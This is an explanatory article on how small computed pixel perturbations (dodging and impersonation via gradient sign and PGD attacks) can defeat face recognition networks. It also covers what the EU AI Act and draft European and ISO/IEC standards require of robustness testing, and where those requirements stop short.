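# Testing facial recognition against adversarial pixel perturbations: what a conformity test would have to specify

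## How can small pixel changes defeat a face recognition system?

Facial recognition automatically compares face images to establish who a person is. Phones use it to unlock, border gates to check travellers against their passport photographs, and police to search stored collections for an unknown face. Almost all current systems depend on a deep neural network, a program whose parameters (often tens of millions of numbers) are set by training on example images. The good ones rarely make mistakes on ordinary photographs. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports accuracy above 99.8% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of test photographs.

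The same networks have a weakness that ordinary photographs do not reveal. Someone who can work out how the network responds to each pixel can make small changes to a face image, often too small for a person to notice, that cause the system to miss the person shown or match that person to somebody else. Researchers use the term adversarial perturbation for a small change to an input that is computed to make a system give a wrong output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, credit the discovery of this weakness to slightly earlier work on general image classifiers, and face networks inherited it.

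The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including those for remote biometric identification, to resist such inputs. Anyone testing for this has to know where in the system the attack acts and exactly what it changes.

### From photograph to decision

A face recognition system works in stages. A camera captures an image, and a detector, usually a separate neural network, finds the face and draws a box around it. Alignment software then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the picture until they sit in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an early and influential face network, from 98.87% to 99.63%.

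The result is a small, standardised crop. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used five facial points to produce crops of 112 by 112 pixels, and many later attack studies use the same size. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, so the network receives 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 numbers.

The network turns those numbers into an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers (512 in ArcFace) that represents the face. Training moves the embeddings of one person's photographs closer together and those of different people further apart. ArcFace scales every embedding to the same length, so embeddings differ only in direction, and the natural way to compare two faces is by the angle between their embeddings. Most systems use the cosine of that angle, called the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

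Deng and colleagues measured how well this separates people. With one of their smaller training sets, the embedding of a photograph from Labeled Faces in the Wild lay on average 28 degrees from the centre of all that person's embeddings, and that centre lay on average 67 degrees from the nearest other person's centre. The corresponding cosines are roughly 0.88 and 0.40. The gap between these averages is comfortable, but a turned head or an age difference of some years widens the angle between two photographs of the same person, and the angles for same-person and different-person pairs then begin to overlap.

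Similarity scores for same-person and different-person pairs overlap, so a system needs an operating threshold, the score above which it declares a match. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts at a given threshold, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. *A Tale of Two Errors*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a phone, where a reasonable setting might let in one stranger in 10,000 and turn away the owner once in 100,000 tries. Both rates describe people who present themselves as who they are. A very low FMR means that a random stranger seldom gets through, but it doesn't measure how often a stranger could get through by computing pixel changes that produce a match.

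The phone performs verification, a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a person is who he or she claims to be. Identification is a one-to-many search that checks which person in a gallery of enrolled faces, if any, matches the face presented. Each search involves many comparisons, so there are more chances for error. If each comparison had an FMR of one in 10,000 and the gallery held 10,000 strangers, the chance of at least one false match would be about 63% (treating the comparisons as independent, which is a simplification). Operators of large galleries therefore need much stricter thresholds. NIST (2019) uses separate error rates for searches. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard on the subject, defines these rates. The false-positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the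 gallery that return somebody. The false-negative identification rate is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person.

### What the attacker is looking for

Let x be the face crop under attack, r the stored reference image, s(x, r) the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and τ the operating threshold. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, with one number for each of the crop's 37,632 values. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, measured by a stated norm (a rule for reducing a list of numbers to a single size). The most common choice is the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, under which no value may change by more than ε. With a budget of 8/255, each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may go up or down by at most 8 levels. Other norms and budgets are possible, so a test has to specify both.

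In a dodging attack x and r show the same person, and the attacker wants the system to miss the match:

find δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε such that s(x + δ, r) < τ.

In an impersonation attack they show different people, and the attacker wants a match that should not exist:

find δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε such that s(x + δ, r) > τ.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) set up the problem in nearly the same way in *RobFR*, a benchmark of face recognition under attack, but they measure distance between embeddings, while the formulas above measure similarity. Papers differ more in their terms than in their mathematics. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation", and Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) call it "evasion" in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*.

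Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder than dodging. This is probably because a dodging attack only has to move the embedding far enough from the person's own reference, in any direction, whereas an impersonation attack has to bring it close to one particular other face. In identification, dodging can become harder and impersonation easier. To escape a watchlist that holds five photographs of him, a person must get his similarity score below the threshold for all five, while someone content to match anybody in a gallery of a million people has a million possible targets.

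Under this definition, a perfectly informative test would measure worst-case robustness. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, express this as the probability that no permitted change flips the decision for a randomly drawn pair of images. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a realistic network, so testers run attacks and count how often they succeed. This can prove that a damaging perturbation exists, but not that none does.

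### How the attacker computes the change

An attacker can use the gradient of the score to find a perturbation, whereas trying perturbations at random would be hopeless. The gradient lists, for every value in the crop, how fast the score rises or falls as that value increases. The routine that computes gradients for training a network can also compute this one.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient in the bluntest way. It ignores how large each entry is and looks only at whether it is positive or negative. Every value then moves by the full budget in the direction that helps. For impersonation:

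x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x, r))

where ∇ₓ s is the gradient with respect to the crop. For dodging, the plus becomes a minus. The original method worked on a classifier's error over a fixed list of labels. As Deb, Mistry and Parthe (2023), in *AdvBiom*, point out, a deployed face system has no fixed list, because operators keep enrolling new people, so attacks on faces work on the similarity between embeddings.

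Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where the gradient sign method takes one large one. After each step it recomputes the gradient at the new position, and if any value has strayed outside the budget it pulls that value back to the limit:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ s(xₜ, r)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat both methods as attempts at the same maximisation, one crude and one thorough. To test how much the result depends on the starting point, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget for a handful of images. The runs finished at very similar levels of damage, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture from this that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will seldom do much better than PGD. The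 evidence comes from small images of digits and everyday objects, so it is encouraging but not conclusive for faces.

Deb and colleagues demonstrate both methods on ArcFace with a threshold of 0.36, which corresponds to a false accept rate (in effect an FMR) of 0.1%. They compared a photograph of Tiger Woods with perturbed copies of itself. An unaltered copy would score 1. The gradient sign method reduced the score to 0.27 and PGD reduced it to 0.12, although the PGD version was also easier for a person to spot. One photograph is not enough to establish a success rate, but both drops are large. A real dodging attack would need a smaller drop, because a working system compares the probe with a different photograph of the person, and that score starts below 1.

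This assumes that the attacker can obtain the gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and computes the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and may only be able to submit images and observe the scores or decisions the system returns. A transfer attack is a black-box attack that can work without even those queries, because the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model, called a surrogate, and then uses it on the target system. Transfer attacks work often enough that Tremoço and colleagues built a competition on them, with a publicly available ArcFace model as the surrogate.

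### A worked example, with invented numbers

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a mostly arithmetic explanation of why changes nobody can see can move a score so far. A made-up example illustrates it. The example is linearised, meaning that it treats the score as responding to each value at a constant rate, which real networks do only approximately.

Suppose the 112 by 112 colour crop, with its values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, shows a stranger whose similarity to the target is 0.10, and the threshold is 0.40. Suppose also that the score's average sensitivity, ignoring signs, is 0.0005 per value, meaning that changing one value from 0 to 1 would shift the score by that much on average. With a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, changing one value would shift the score by less than 0.00002 on average.

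But there are 37,632 of them, and the attacker knows which way to push each one, so the shifts all add up:

37,632 × 0.0005 × 8/255 ≈ 0.59

The score climbs from 0.10 to 0.69, well past the threshold. A smaller change than the full budget would have been enough, as 5 levels out of 255 would have brought the score to about 0.47. In general, if an input has n values with average sensitivity m, a budget of ε per value can move the score by ε × m × n. With the same budget per value, an attacker can therefore move the score further when the input has more pixels.

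Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect than the computed perturbation. Suppose the noise also moves every value by 8 levels, but up or down at random. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. If all the sensitivities are equal in size, the typical net shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.003, which moves the score from 0.10 to about 0.097 or 0.103. The computed perturbation changes each value by the same amount but shifts the score about 194 times as much.

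In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit recogniser misread 89.4% of images altered by the gradient sign method. Training it with random noise of the same maximum size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training it on images altered by the gradient sign method reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Random noise almost never shifts the pixels in the directions that cause errors, so a system that copes well with grainy photographs may have no resistance to an attack.

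The linear approximation has limits. In the example, a budget of 16/255 would give a score of 1.28, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. More seriously, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and found that an image and its gradient-sign counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network's response changes slope more often along the attack direction than along a random one. This counts against linearity as a full explanation of why adversarial perturbations exist, though the sum of many small pushes is still a useful first approximation. It is also a good reason to prefer PGD, which recomputes the gradient as the image changes instead of relying on the one computed at the starting image.

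### The model and the system around it

Everything so far concerns the model, the network that turns a crop into an embedding. Customers buy and operators run a system, and the model is one part of it. The ISO/IEC standard divides a biometric system into subsystems for data capture, transmission, signal processing, storage, comparison and decision. NIST's explainer also includes policies and the environment. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021) note in *Biometrics* that a breakdown can begin in any module.

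Some of these parts make the attack harder. Yang and colleagues detected, aligned and cropped the faces in advance, so their perturbations did not have to survive those steps. An attacker who submits a whole photograph must contend with a face detector that may place the box slightly differently and with resizing that blends neighbouring pixels. Compression during transmission may remove fine detail, and a quality check may reject the image and require another. The operator may also have added a separate detector for signs of tampering, which Tremoço and colleagues consider easier to fit to an existing system than a more robust model. An attacker who works through the camera, with a printed pattern or an accessory, faces other obstacles.

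Other parts of the system are open to attacks that a test of the model alone would miss. Deb and colleagues describe an attacker who perturbs the enrolled images and leaves the probe image untouched, so that people no longer match their own records. Whether this attack is possible depends on who has write access to the gallery of enrolled images, which testing the model can't determine.

The threshold is also part of the system, since the operator can change it without changing the model. Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each model its best accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild. For their ArcFace model, this was a cosine similarity of about 0.28, whereas Deb and colleagues used 0.36. The two groups may have used different copies of ArcFace, so their scores are not strictly interchangeable, but the gap is large enough to matter. Deb and colleagues also tried an attack that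 slightly shifts facial landmarks, which reduced the similarity to 0.33. That was low enough to evade recognition at their threshold, but at 0.28 the system would still have recognised him.

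## What does the EU AI Act require of face recognition systems under attack?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) bans a few uses of AI, regulates most others lightly, and puts its strictest product requirements on high-risk systems. Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not require a face recognition system outside that class to withstand adversarial perturbations.

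### Which face recognition is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Point 1, on biometrics, covers emotion recognition, the categorisation of people by sensitive or protected attributes, and remote biometric identification. A system that establishes who somebody is falls under point 1 only as remote biometric identification, which means it must aim to identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Point 1 expressly excludes systems whose sole purpose is verification.

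Many one-to-many searches fall outside the class as well, because the people concerned take an active part. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published for consultation in May, apply the conditions to dozens of cases, including these:

| Use | Remote biometric identification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone or logging in to a bank account | No | Verification |
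| Border gate that compares a traveller with the photograph in the passport chip | No | Verification |
| The same gate, if it also searches a criminal database | Yes | Goes beyond verification |
| Police search with a photograph taken in custody after an arrest | No | The suspect is actively involved |
| Terrorism watchlist check at a marked entry point to a public event | No | Visitors knowingly step in front of the sensor |
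| Surveillance cameras on the walls or ceilings of a metro station | Yes | No active involvement |
| Search for a burglary suspect filmed by a private security camera | Yes | No active involvement |

It is hard to see why the border gate counts as remote and the event entrance does not, since in both cases a person walks up to a sensor and the system searches a list of wanted people. One possible explanation is that visitors to the event know about the search, whereas travellers at the gate knowingly take part only in the passport check. If that is the reason, the final guidelines should include it.

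The Act distinguishes between face recognition systems by their effects on fundamental rights, not by their security needs. One of its recitals (non-binding explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles) justifies excluding verification systems because they probably have a minor impact on those rights compared with systems that can process many people without their involvement. A system that verifies faces to control access to a bank account or a power plant therefore falls outside Article 15, although other laws may impose security duties on it. The systems still covered are mostly ones that people would want to hide from, so dodging is the obvious threat, though an impersonation attack could also send the police after an innocent person. These are all identification systems, while much of the research on attacks compares pairs of images, and this difference matters when a test has to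 set a pass mark.

Article 5 prohibits the police from using real-time remote identification in publicly accessible spaces, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Systems for these excepted uses are high-risk, and so are systems that search recordings afterwards or serve private customers. Article 6(3) lets a provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its name) keep a system in Annex III out of the high-risk class by arguing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. The provider makes this assessment itself, but has to document it and register the system. On the European Commission's reading, a face search would seldom qualify, because a system that produces a specific recommendation or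 evaluation of a case isn't merely preparatory.

### What Article 15 demands

Article 15(1) of the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). It gives no figure or test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that Article 9 tolerates some remaining risk as long as it is acceptable, and that under Article 8 the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The required level will therefore rise as defences improve.

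"Consistent" is no better defined. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in a performance measure over time could count as consistency. This works reasonably well for ordinary accuracy, but less well for resistance to attack, which can drop suddenly when somebody publishes a better attack, even if the provider hasn't changed the model.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies, together with metrology and benchmarking authorities. The Commission does not have to develop these itself, and the paragraph sets no deadline. The measurements concern accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". The paragraph does not mention cybersecurity, but that last phrase is probably broad enough to include it.

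Paragraph 3 obliges the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. For face recognition, these metrics would naturally be the false match and false non-match rates, or their equivalents for searches, at a stated threshold. A system can score well on all of them and still fail under attack. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the instructions to give the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. But a provider that tested only with a weak attack could truthfully report a good result.

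Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, such as a failed camera or a detector that finds a face on an advertising poster. Providers must take both technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The paragraph also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. For example, if a face recognition system added every accepted photograph to the matching person's record and learned from it, one false match would put a stranger's face in the record and make the next false match more likely.

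Paragraph 5 covers adversarial perturbations. It first requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, they must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for a list of attacks. These include adversarial examples, also called model evasion, which the Act describes as inputs meant to cause the model to make a mistake. The others are tampering with training data or pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws", which has no established meaning in machine learning, according to Nolte and colleagues.

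This wording requires a provider to take measures but doesn't specify how well they must work. The provider could train a more resistant network, add a detector for tampered images, or do both. "Where appropriate" gives the provider more discretion. The maker of a sealed camera that sends encrypted images straight to a server could argue that measures against digital perturbations would serve no purpose because nobody can reach the pixels. That argument may be sound for some installations, but it would be weak for a search tool into which officers load pictures from the internet, because anyone can alter a picture before posting it.

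The general rule covers more than the list. Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment to separate AI-specific vulnerabilities from ordinary ones. If replacing the AI model with a program that follows human-written rules would remove a vulnerability, that vulnerability is AI-specific. A pixel pattern computed from a network's gradients would lose its effect, so the weakness it exploits is AI-specific. Unprotected write access to the gallery of enrolled faces would remain just as dangerous, so it is an ordinary system vulnerability. An attacker who plants perturbed images in the gallery exploits both kinds of vulnerability.

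### Robustness or cybersecurity?

Nolte and colleagues argue that resistance to adversarial perturbations falls under the Act's cybersecurity requirement, although machine-learning researchers call it "adversarial robustness", which suggests paragraph 4, on robustness. On their reading, the Act uses "robustness" for failures with unintentional causes and "cybersecurity" for failures caused deliberately. The Act's "robustness" therefore corresponds to what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, such as coping with noise or with images from a new type of camera.

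The main evidence against them is Recital 27, which describes "technical robustness" as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Article 15 uses similar language for cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues explain this as a leftover from drafting. The 2019 expert guidelines on which the Act builds placed resistance to attack under technical robustness and didn't mention cybersecurity, and the Commission's 2020 White Paper still grouped such resistance with robustness and accuracy. The Commission's 2021 draft law moved it to cybersecurity, but the recital kept the older wording.

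Their reading is the better one, because recitals don't bind and paragraph 5 explicitly names adversarial examples. It is also supported by the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 and has a recital that lists "poor robustness or accuracy" separately from "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties". The line between robustness and cybersecurity isn't perfectly clear, however. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity to include accidental causes, and the AI Act relies on certificates issued under that 2019 act.

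The label has practical effects because paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5 requires it only to be "resilient", with solutions appropriate to the risk. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for attacks is slightly lower, and suggest this is because a provider has less control over what outsiders do than over its own errors. I would not rely much on this difference, because the same allowances for the state of the art and for acceptable remaining risk apply to both.

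Two other effects are clearer. First, paragraph 4 requires both technical and organisational measures, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, so it does not explicitly include staff training or a second check by an officer in the provider's defence against attack. Second, a provider can use a cybersecurity certificate as a shortcut to prove compliance only with requirements that count as cybersecurity.

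### A duty on systems, research on models

The Act regulates AI systems. It sets separate requirements for models only if they are general-purpose, such as large language models. Research on adversarial perturbations, however, mostly tests a network by itself rather than the complete system.

Nolte and colleagues conclude from the list in paragraph 5 that a provider must assess each component individually and then derive the performance of the whole system from the separate results. Individual assessments make sense because a weak component is easier to find and repair in isolation, but the results are hard to combine. Suppose a tamper detector catches 95% of the perturbed images in a standard collection and the network withstands half of them. Multiplying their failure rates would assume that the two components fail independently, but an attacker can search for a perturbation that defeats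 both at once. Only a test of the components working together would show how often that succeeds.

The choice of metric causes a similar problem. Researchers often measure robustness by the gap between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy on perturbed ones, and Nolte and colleagues warn that the same model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. Suppose a face recognition system makes 19 false non-matches on 1,000 same-person pairs and 1 false match on 1,000 different-person pairs, so its overall accuracy is 99%. If an impersonation attack raises the false matches from 1 to 100, overall accuracy falls only to about 94%, but the false match rate rises from 0.1% to 10%. A provider free to choose its metric could report either figure.

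### Who checks the system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements. For most Annex III categories, the provider does this alone, which the Act calls internal control. For biometrics, however, the route depends on harmonised standards, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. These are European standards whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

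If the provider of a biometric system has applied harmonised standards, it may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated for the purpose. The provider must use a notified body if no harmonised standard exists and no common specification is available, if it has applied the standard only in part, or if common specifications exist and it hasn't used them. Where the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

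Because the standards are missing, a provider can't certify its own face recognition system, but it can still sell the system if a notified body approves it. Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and it can demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. These powers would help considerably in running a serious attack, but Annex VII doesn't specify which attack to run or what result is good enough. Two notified bodies could therefore reach opposite but defensible conclusions about the same system.

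Providers may pick any notified body, which gives them some incentive to pick a lenient one. But when the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. This is the public body that polices products already on sale. For EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. Many buyers of remote identification systems are police forces, so public authorities that don't ordinarily run attacks on neural networks may have to do much of the testing.

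If a harmonised standard were published, a provider that applied it in full could return to internal control, with no outside check required before sale. A vague standard that only required providers to consider adversarial examples would let a company choose a mild attack, pass its own test and benefit from the presumption of conformity. The Commission could guard against this by publishing the standard with a restriction on the part about attacks, which would keep the notified body involved for that part.

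### Substitutes for a harmonised standard

Article 41 allows the Commission to write the technical rules itself, as common specifications, if two conditions are met. First, it must have requested a standard, and the standardisation organisations must have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered something that doesn't fit the request or takes too little account of fundamental rights. Second, no suitable harmonised standard has appeared in the Official Journal or is likely to appear within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent and, for biometrics, must also use a notified body.

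The Commission's original request for standards, which included specifications for robustness and cybersecurity, set a deadline of 30 April 2025, as Nolte and colleagues record. In July 2026, the EU's amending regulation still cited the delayed availability of standards and common specifications as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Work was continuing in late November, when Teresa Anjinho, the EU's Ombudswoman, pressed the Commission over the openness of the organisations drafting the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

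Under Article 42(2), a system with a certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under the Cybersecurity Act is also presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only in so far as the certificate or statement covers them. A certificate for encryption, access control and software updates is not evidence that a face recognition system resists pixel perturbations, because these exploit a network that is working as built.

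The 2026 amendment added a parallel rule for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that meets the conditions of that law is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A recital in the amendment limits this effect to requirements that the product's declaration of conformity covers, which leaves little room to use the rule to avoid adversarial testing. A provider would still need evidence on adversarial examples to support the declaration, and so would still need a test.

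### When the duties begin, and who is ready

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including remote biometric identification. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the publication of standards. Article 15 will therefore bind providers from December 2027 even if nobody has agreed on a test by then.

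A system already on the market before that date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union's amendment applies this to a type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling identical units without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but private operators have no such deadline. Unfortunately, replacing a vulnerable network with a more resistant one might well count as a significant change, so a provider that improves its defences could face the full assessment while a competitor that keeps its old network does not.

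DEKRA, a German testing company, and the British Standards Institution gained accreditation in 2026. Accreditation attests to an assessor's competence, but an assessor may carry out assessments under the AI Act only if a state has designated it, and only for the types of system its designation covers. The amendment introduced a list of codes for these types. One code covers remote biometric identification, and another covers machine-learning systems that process images and video. The codes specify what an assessor may examine but contain no test methods.

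Providers can also test their systems before the formal assessment. Herta, a Spanish face recognition company, took part in Spain's regulatory sandbox, where providers develop and test systems under an authority's supervision for a limited time before sale. The plan that each provider agrees with the authority determines what gets tested, so taking part doesn't in itself show that anyone attacked the system. In 2026, researchers put a facial emotion recognition system through a trial self-certification. Emotion recognition falls under the same point of Annex III as remote identification and follows the same assessment rules. A provider doing the same can choose its own criteria, look for weaknesses and document the repairs, all of which a notified body would want to see. But without a harmonised standard or common specification to apply, it can't use the result in place of the notified body's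 assessment.

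## Do existing standards and test schemes say how to run the test?

No standard now in force sets out a complete test of face recognition against adversarial perturbations. To run one, a laboratory would need to know what access the attacker has, which changes to the image are allowed, how hard to search for a damaging change, which errors to count, and how many errors are acceptable. The AI standards whose text is public name the attack but leave most of these choices to the provider. The biometric standards specify many of them in detail, but for other attacks, such as masks and deepfakes.

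### The European cybersecurity draft

The closest match to Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, both official European standards organisations, wrote it at the Commission's request. The public sample, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), contains the introduction, the scope, many of the definitions and a table of contents, so it gives only headings and page numbers for the clauses on testing. National standards bodies sell the full draft.

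The headings cover the right subjects. Clause 10.3 deals with measures against adversarial attacks. Clause 11.5, on adversarial testing, has subclauses on identifying the relevant attacks, on designing and running the test, and on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria. Another clause, on "life cycle triggers", presumably determines when a provider has to test again.

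The page numbers suggest that these clauses contain little detail. Adversarial testing starts on page 37, below two other headings, and ends on page 38, where confidentiality testing begins. The acceptance criteria share page 39 with two more testing clauses and the start of the next chapter, so they can't be longer than a few paragraphs. They have to cover every kind of high-risk system, and attacks on training data as well as on pixels. They may well require a provider to choose and justify a pass mark, but they are very unlikely to contain one for face recognition. The draft also has no normative references (citations that make another document's contents mandatory), so it doesn't make another standard's test procedure compulsory.

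The draft's definitions are public but imprecise. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that results in "significantly different and unwanted behaviour", without quantifying "small" or "significantly". Suppose a perturbation lowers a wanted man's similarity score from 0.60 to 0.42 on a system with a threshold of 0.40. The system still finds him despite the large drop in his score, so two testers could reasonably disagree about whether its behaviour was significantly different.

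Article 15 treats "adversarial examples" and "model evasion" as two names for the same thing, but the draft defines them separately. In the draft, model evasion is any attack that can alter the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. A brightly patterned mask could therefore count as model evasion even though it is not a small perturbation. A tester needs to know which of the two definitions the testing clause uses.

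According to its scope statement, the standard provides objective criteria for deciding whether a solution is adequate. But one of its principles lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider can justify them in the technical documentation. This is sensible while defences are immature, but it means the notified body will often have to judge the provider's justification instead of checking a test result.

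The German standards institute's catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that the public enquiry on the draft standard ran from 15 May to 15 July 2026. The enquiry was due to start in August 2025 but began more than eight months late. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. Another delay of that length would push publication to late September 2027, about ten weeks before the high-risk rules start to apply. The European Commission would still have to review whether the standard accurately reflects the Act before citing it in the Official Journal.

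### A robustness standard without a text

The Commission requested separate specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the committee at first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of prEN 18229, a framework for trustworthy AI. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* records that robustness became a separate project, Part 5, on 4 August 2026. DIN registered accuracy as Part 4 the same day.

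DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness" and dates the draft edition January 2027, but the abstract describes requirements for transparency. The title is probably out of date, in which case the January draft won't contain the robustness requirements.

DIN's entry for Part 5 has no abstract and no draft. Even a finished Part 5 might not cover adversarial perturbations if, as Nolte and colleagues argue, deliberate attacks belong under cybersecurity.

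The committee has made more progress on management standards than on testing standards. A Luxembourg government fact sheet from Portail Qualité lists EN 18286, on quality management for the AI Act, as published, and the standard on risk management and the first part of the trustworthiness framework as still in development. Providers therefore do not yet have a European standard on how to attack their own systems.

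### Two sentences in the international draft

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. A draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, went out for comment in December 2025. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes adversarial robustness in its general definitions and mentions adversarial testing as an example, but it covers how to measure that robustness in two sentences. One proposes the misclassification rate when inputs undergo "a fixed maximum input perturbation". The other lists the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent (PGD), and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis" as ways to produce the perturbation. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings, and the draft does not explain how a tester would use it to produce a perturbation.

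The two sentences don't specify a norm, a maximum perturbation, a number of steps or restarts, or a pass mark, and any of these can decide the result. In the earlier worked example, a maximum perturbation of 4 levels would bring the stranger's score to 0.395, below the threshold of 0.40, and the attack would fail. At 5 levels it would succeed, so a provider allowed to choose the maximum could determine whether its system passes.

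The result also depends on the attack method. If the threshold in Deb and colleagues' demonstration had been 0.20, the system would have withstood the gradient sign method, which left a score of 0.27, but not PGD, which left 0.12. The draft lists both methods without ranking them.

"Misclassification rate" also has to be adapted for face recognition, since it suits a network that picks from a fixed list of labels. For verification, the natural equivalent is the share of attacked pairs that the system decides wrongly, with dodging and impersonation counted separately. For a search, it would be one of the two identification error rates. The draft refers testers to other ISO/IEC documents for metrics suited to tasks such as classification and regression, so a face recognition laboratory would have to take the attack from this series and the error rates from the biometric series.

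The draft's general rules are more useful. They require providers to set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the context of use and existing good practice, and to justify it in the documentation. This prevents a provider from running the final test and then choosing a pass mark to fit the result. But a provider that sets no threshold at the start of the project can set one during development, using a baseline evaluation, so it may already have a good idea of what its system can pass.

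The draft also offers several ways to measure robustness, and they can rank systems differently. One is the drop in performance between normal and perturbed conditions, and another is the share of test cases that fail. Suppose system A misses 2% of wanted people normally and 30% under attack, while system B misses 40% normally and 60% under attack. System B has the smaller drop (20 percentage points against 28), but it misses twice as many people under attack. A perturbation test for face recognition should at least report the error rate under attack as well as the drop.

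Three other provisions would transfer well to a face recognition test. Testers must evaluate meaningful combinations of perturbations, which could include a computed perturbation on a dimly lit face. They must document any tool or algorithm they use to transform the data. The draft also recommends checking the effect of moving a network to hardware with different arithmetic. The arithmetic changes when a manufacturer stores the parameters with fewer digits to fit the network on a camera's chip, and test results for the original version may then not apply to the product on sale.

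Part 2 of the series, published in 2023, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which try to prove that no permitted change can alter the output. Formal methods still need a perturbation budget, because a provider has to specify the expected response to a perturbation in detail before attempting a proof. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* shows that the European organisations planned to adopt this part unchanged.

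### A catalogue of attacks

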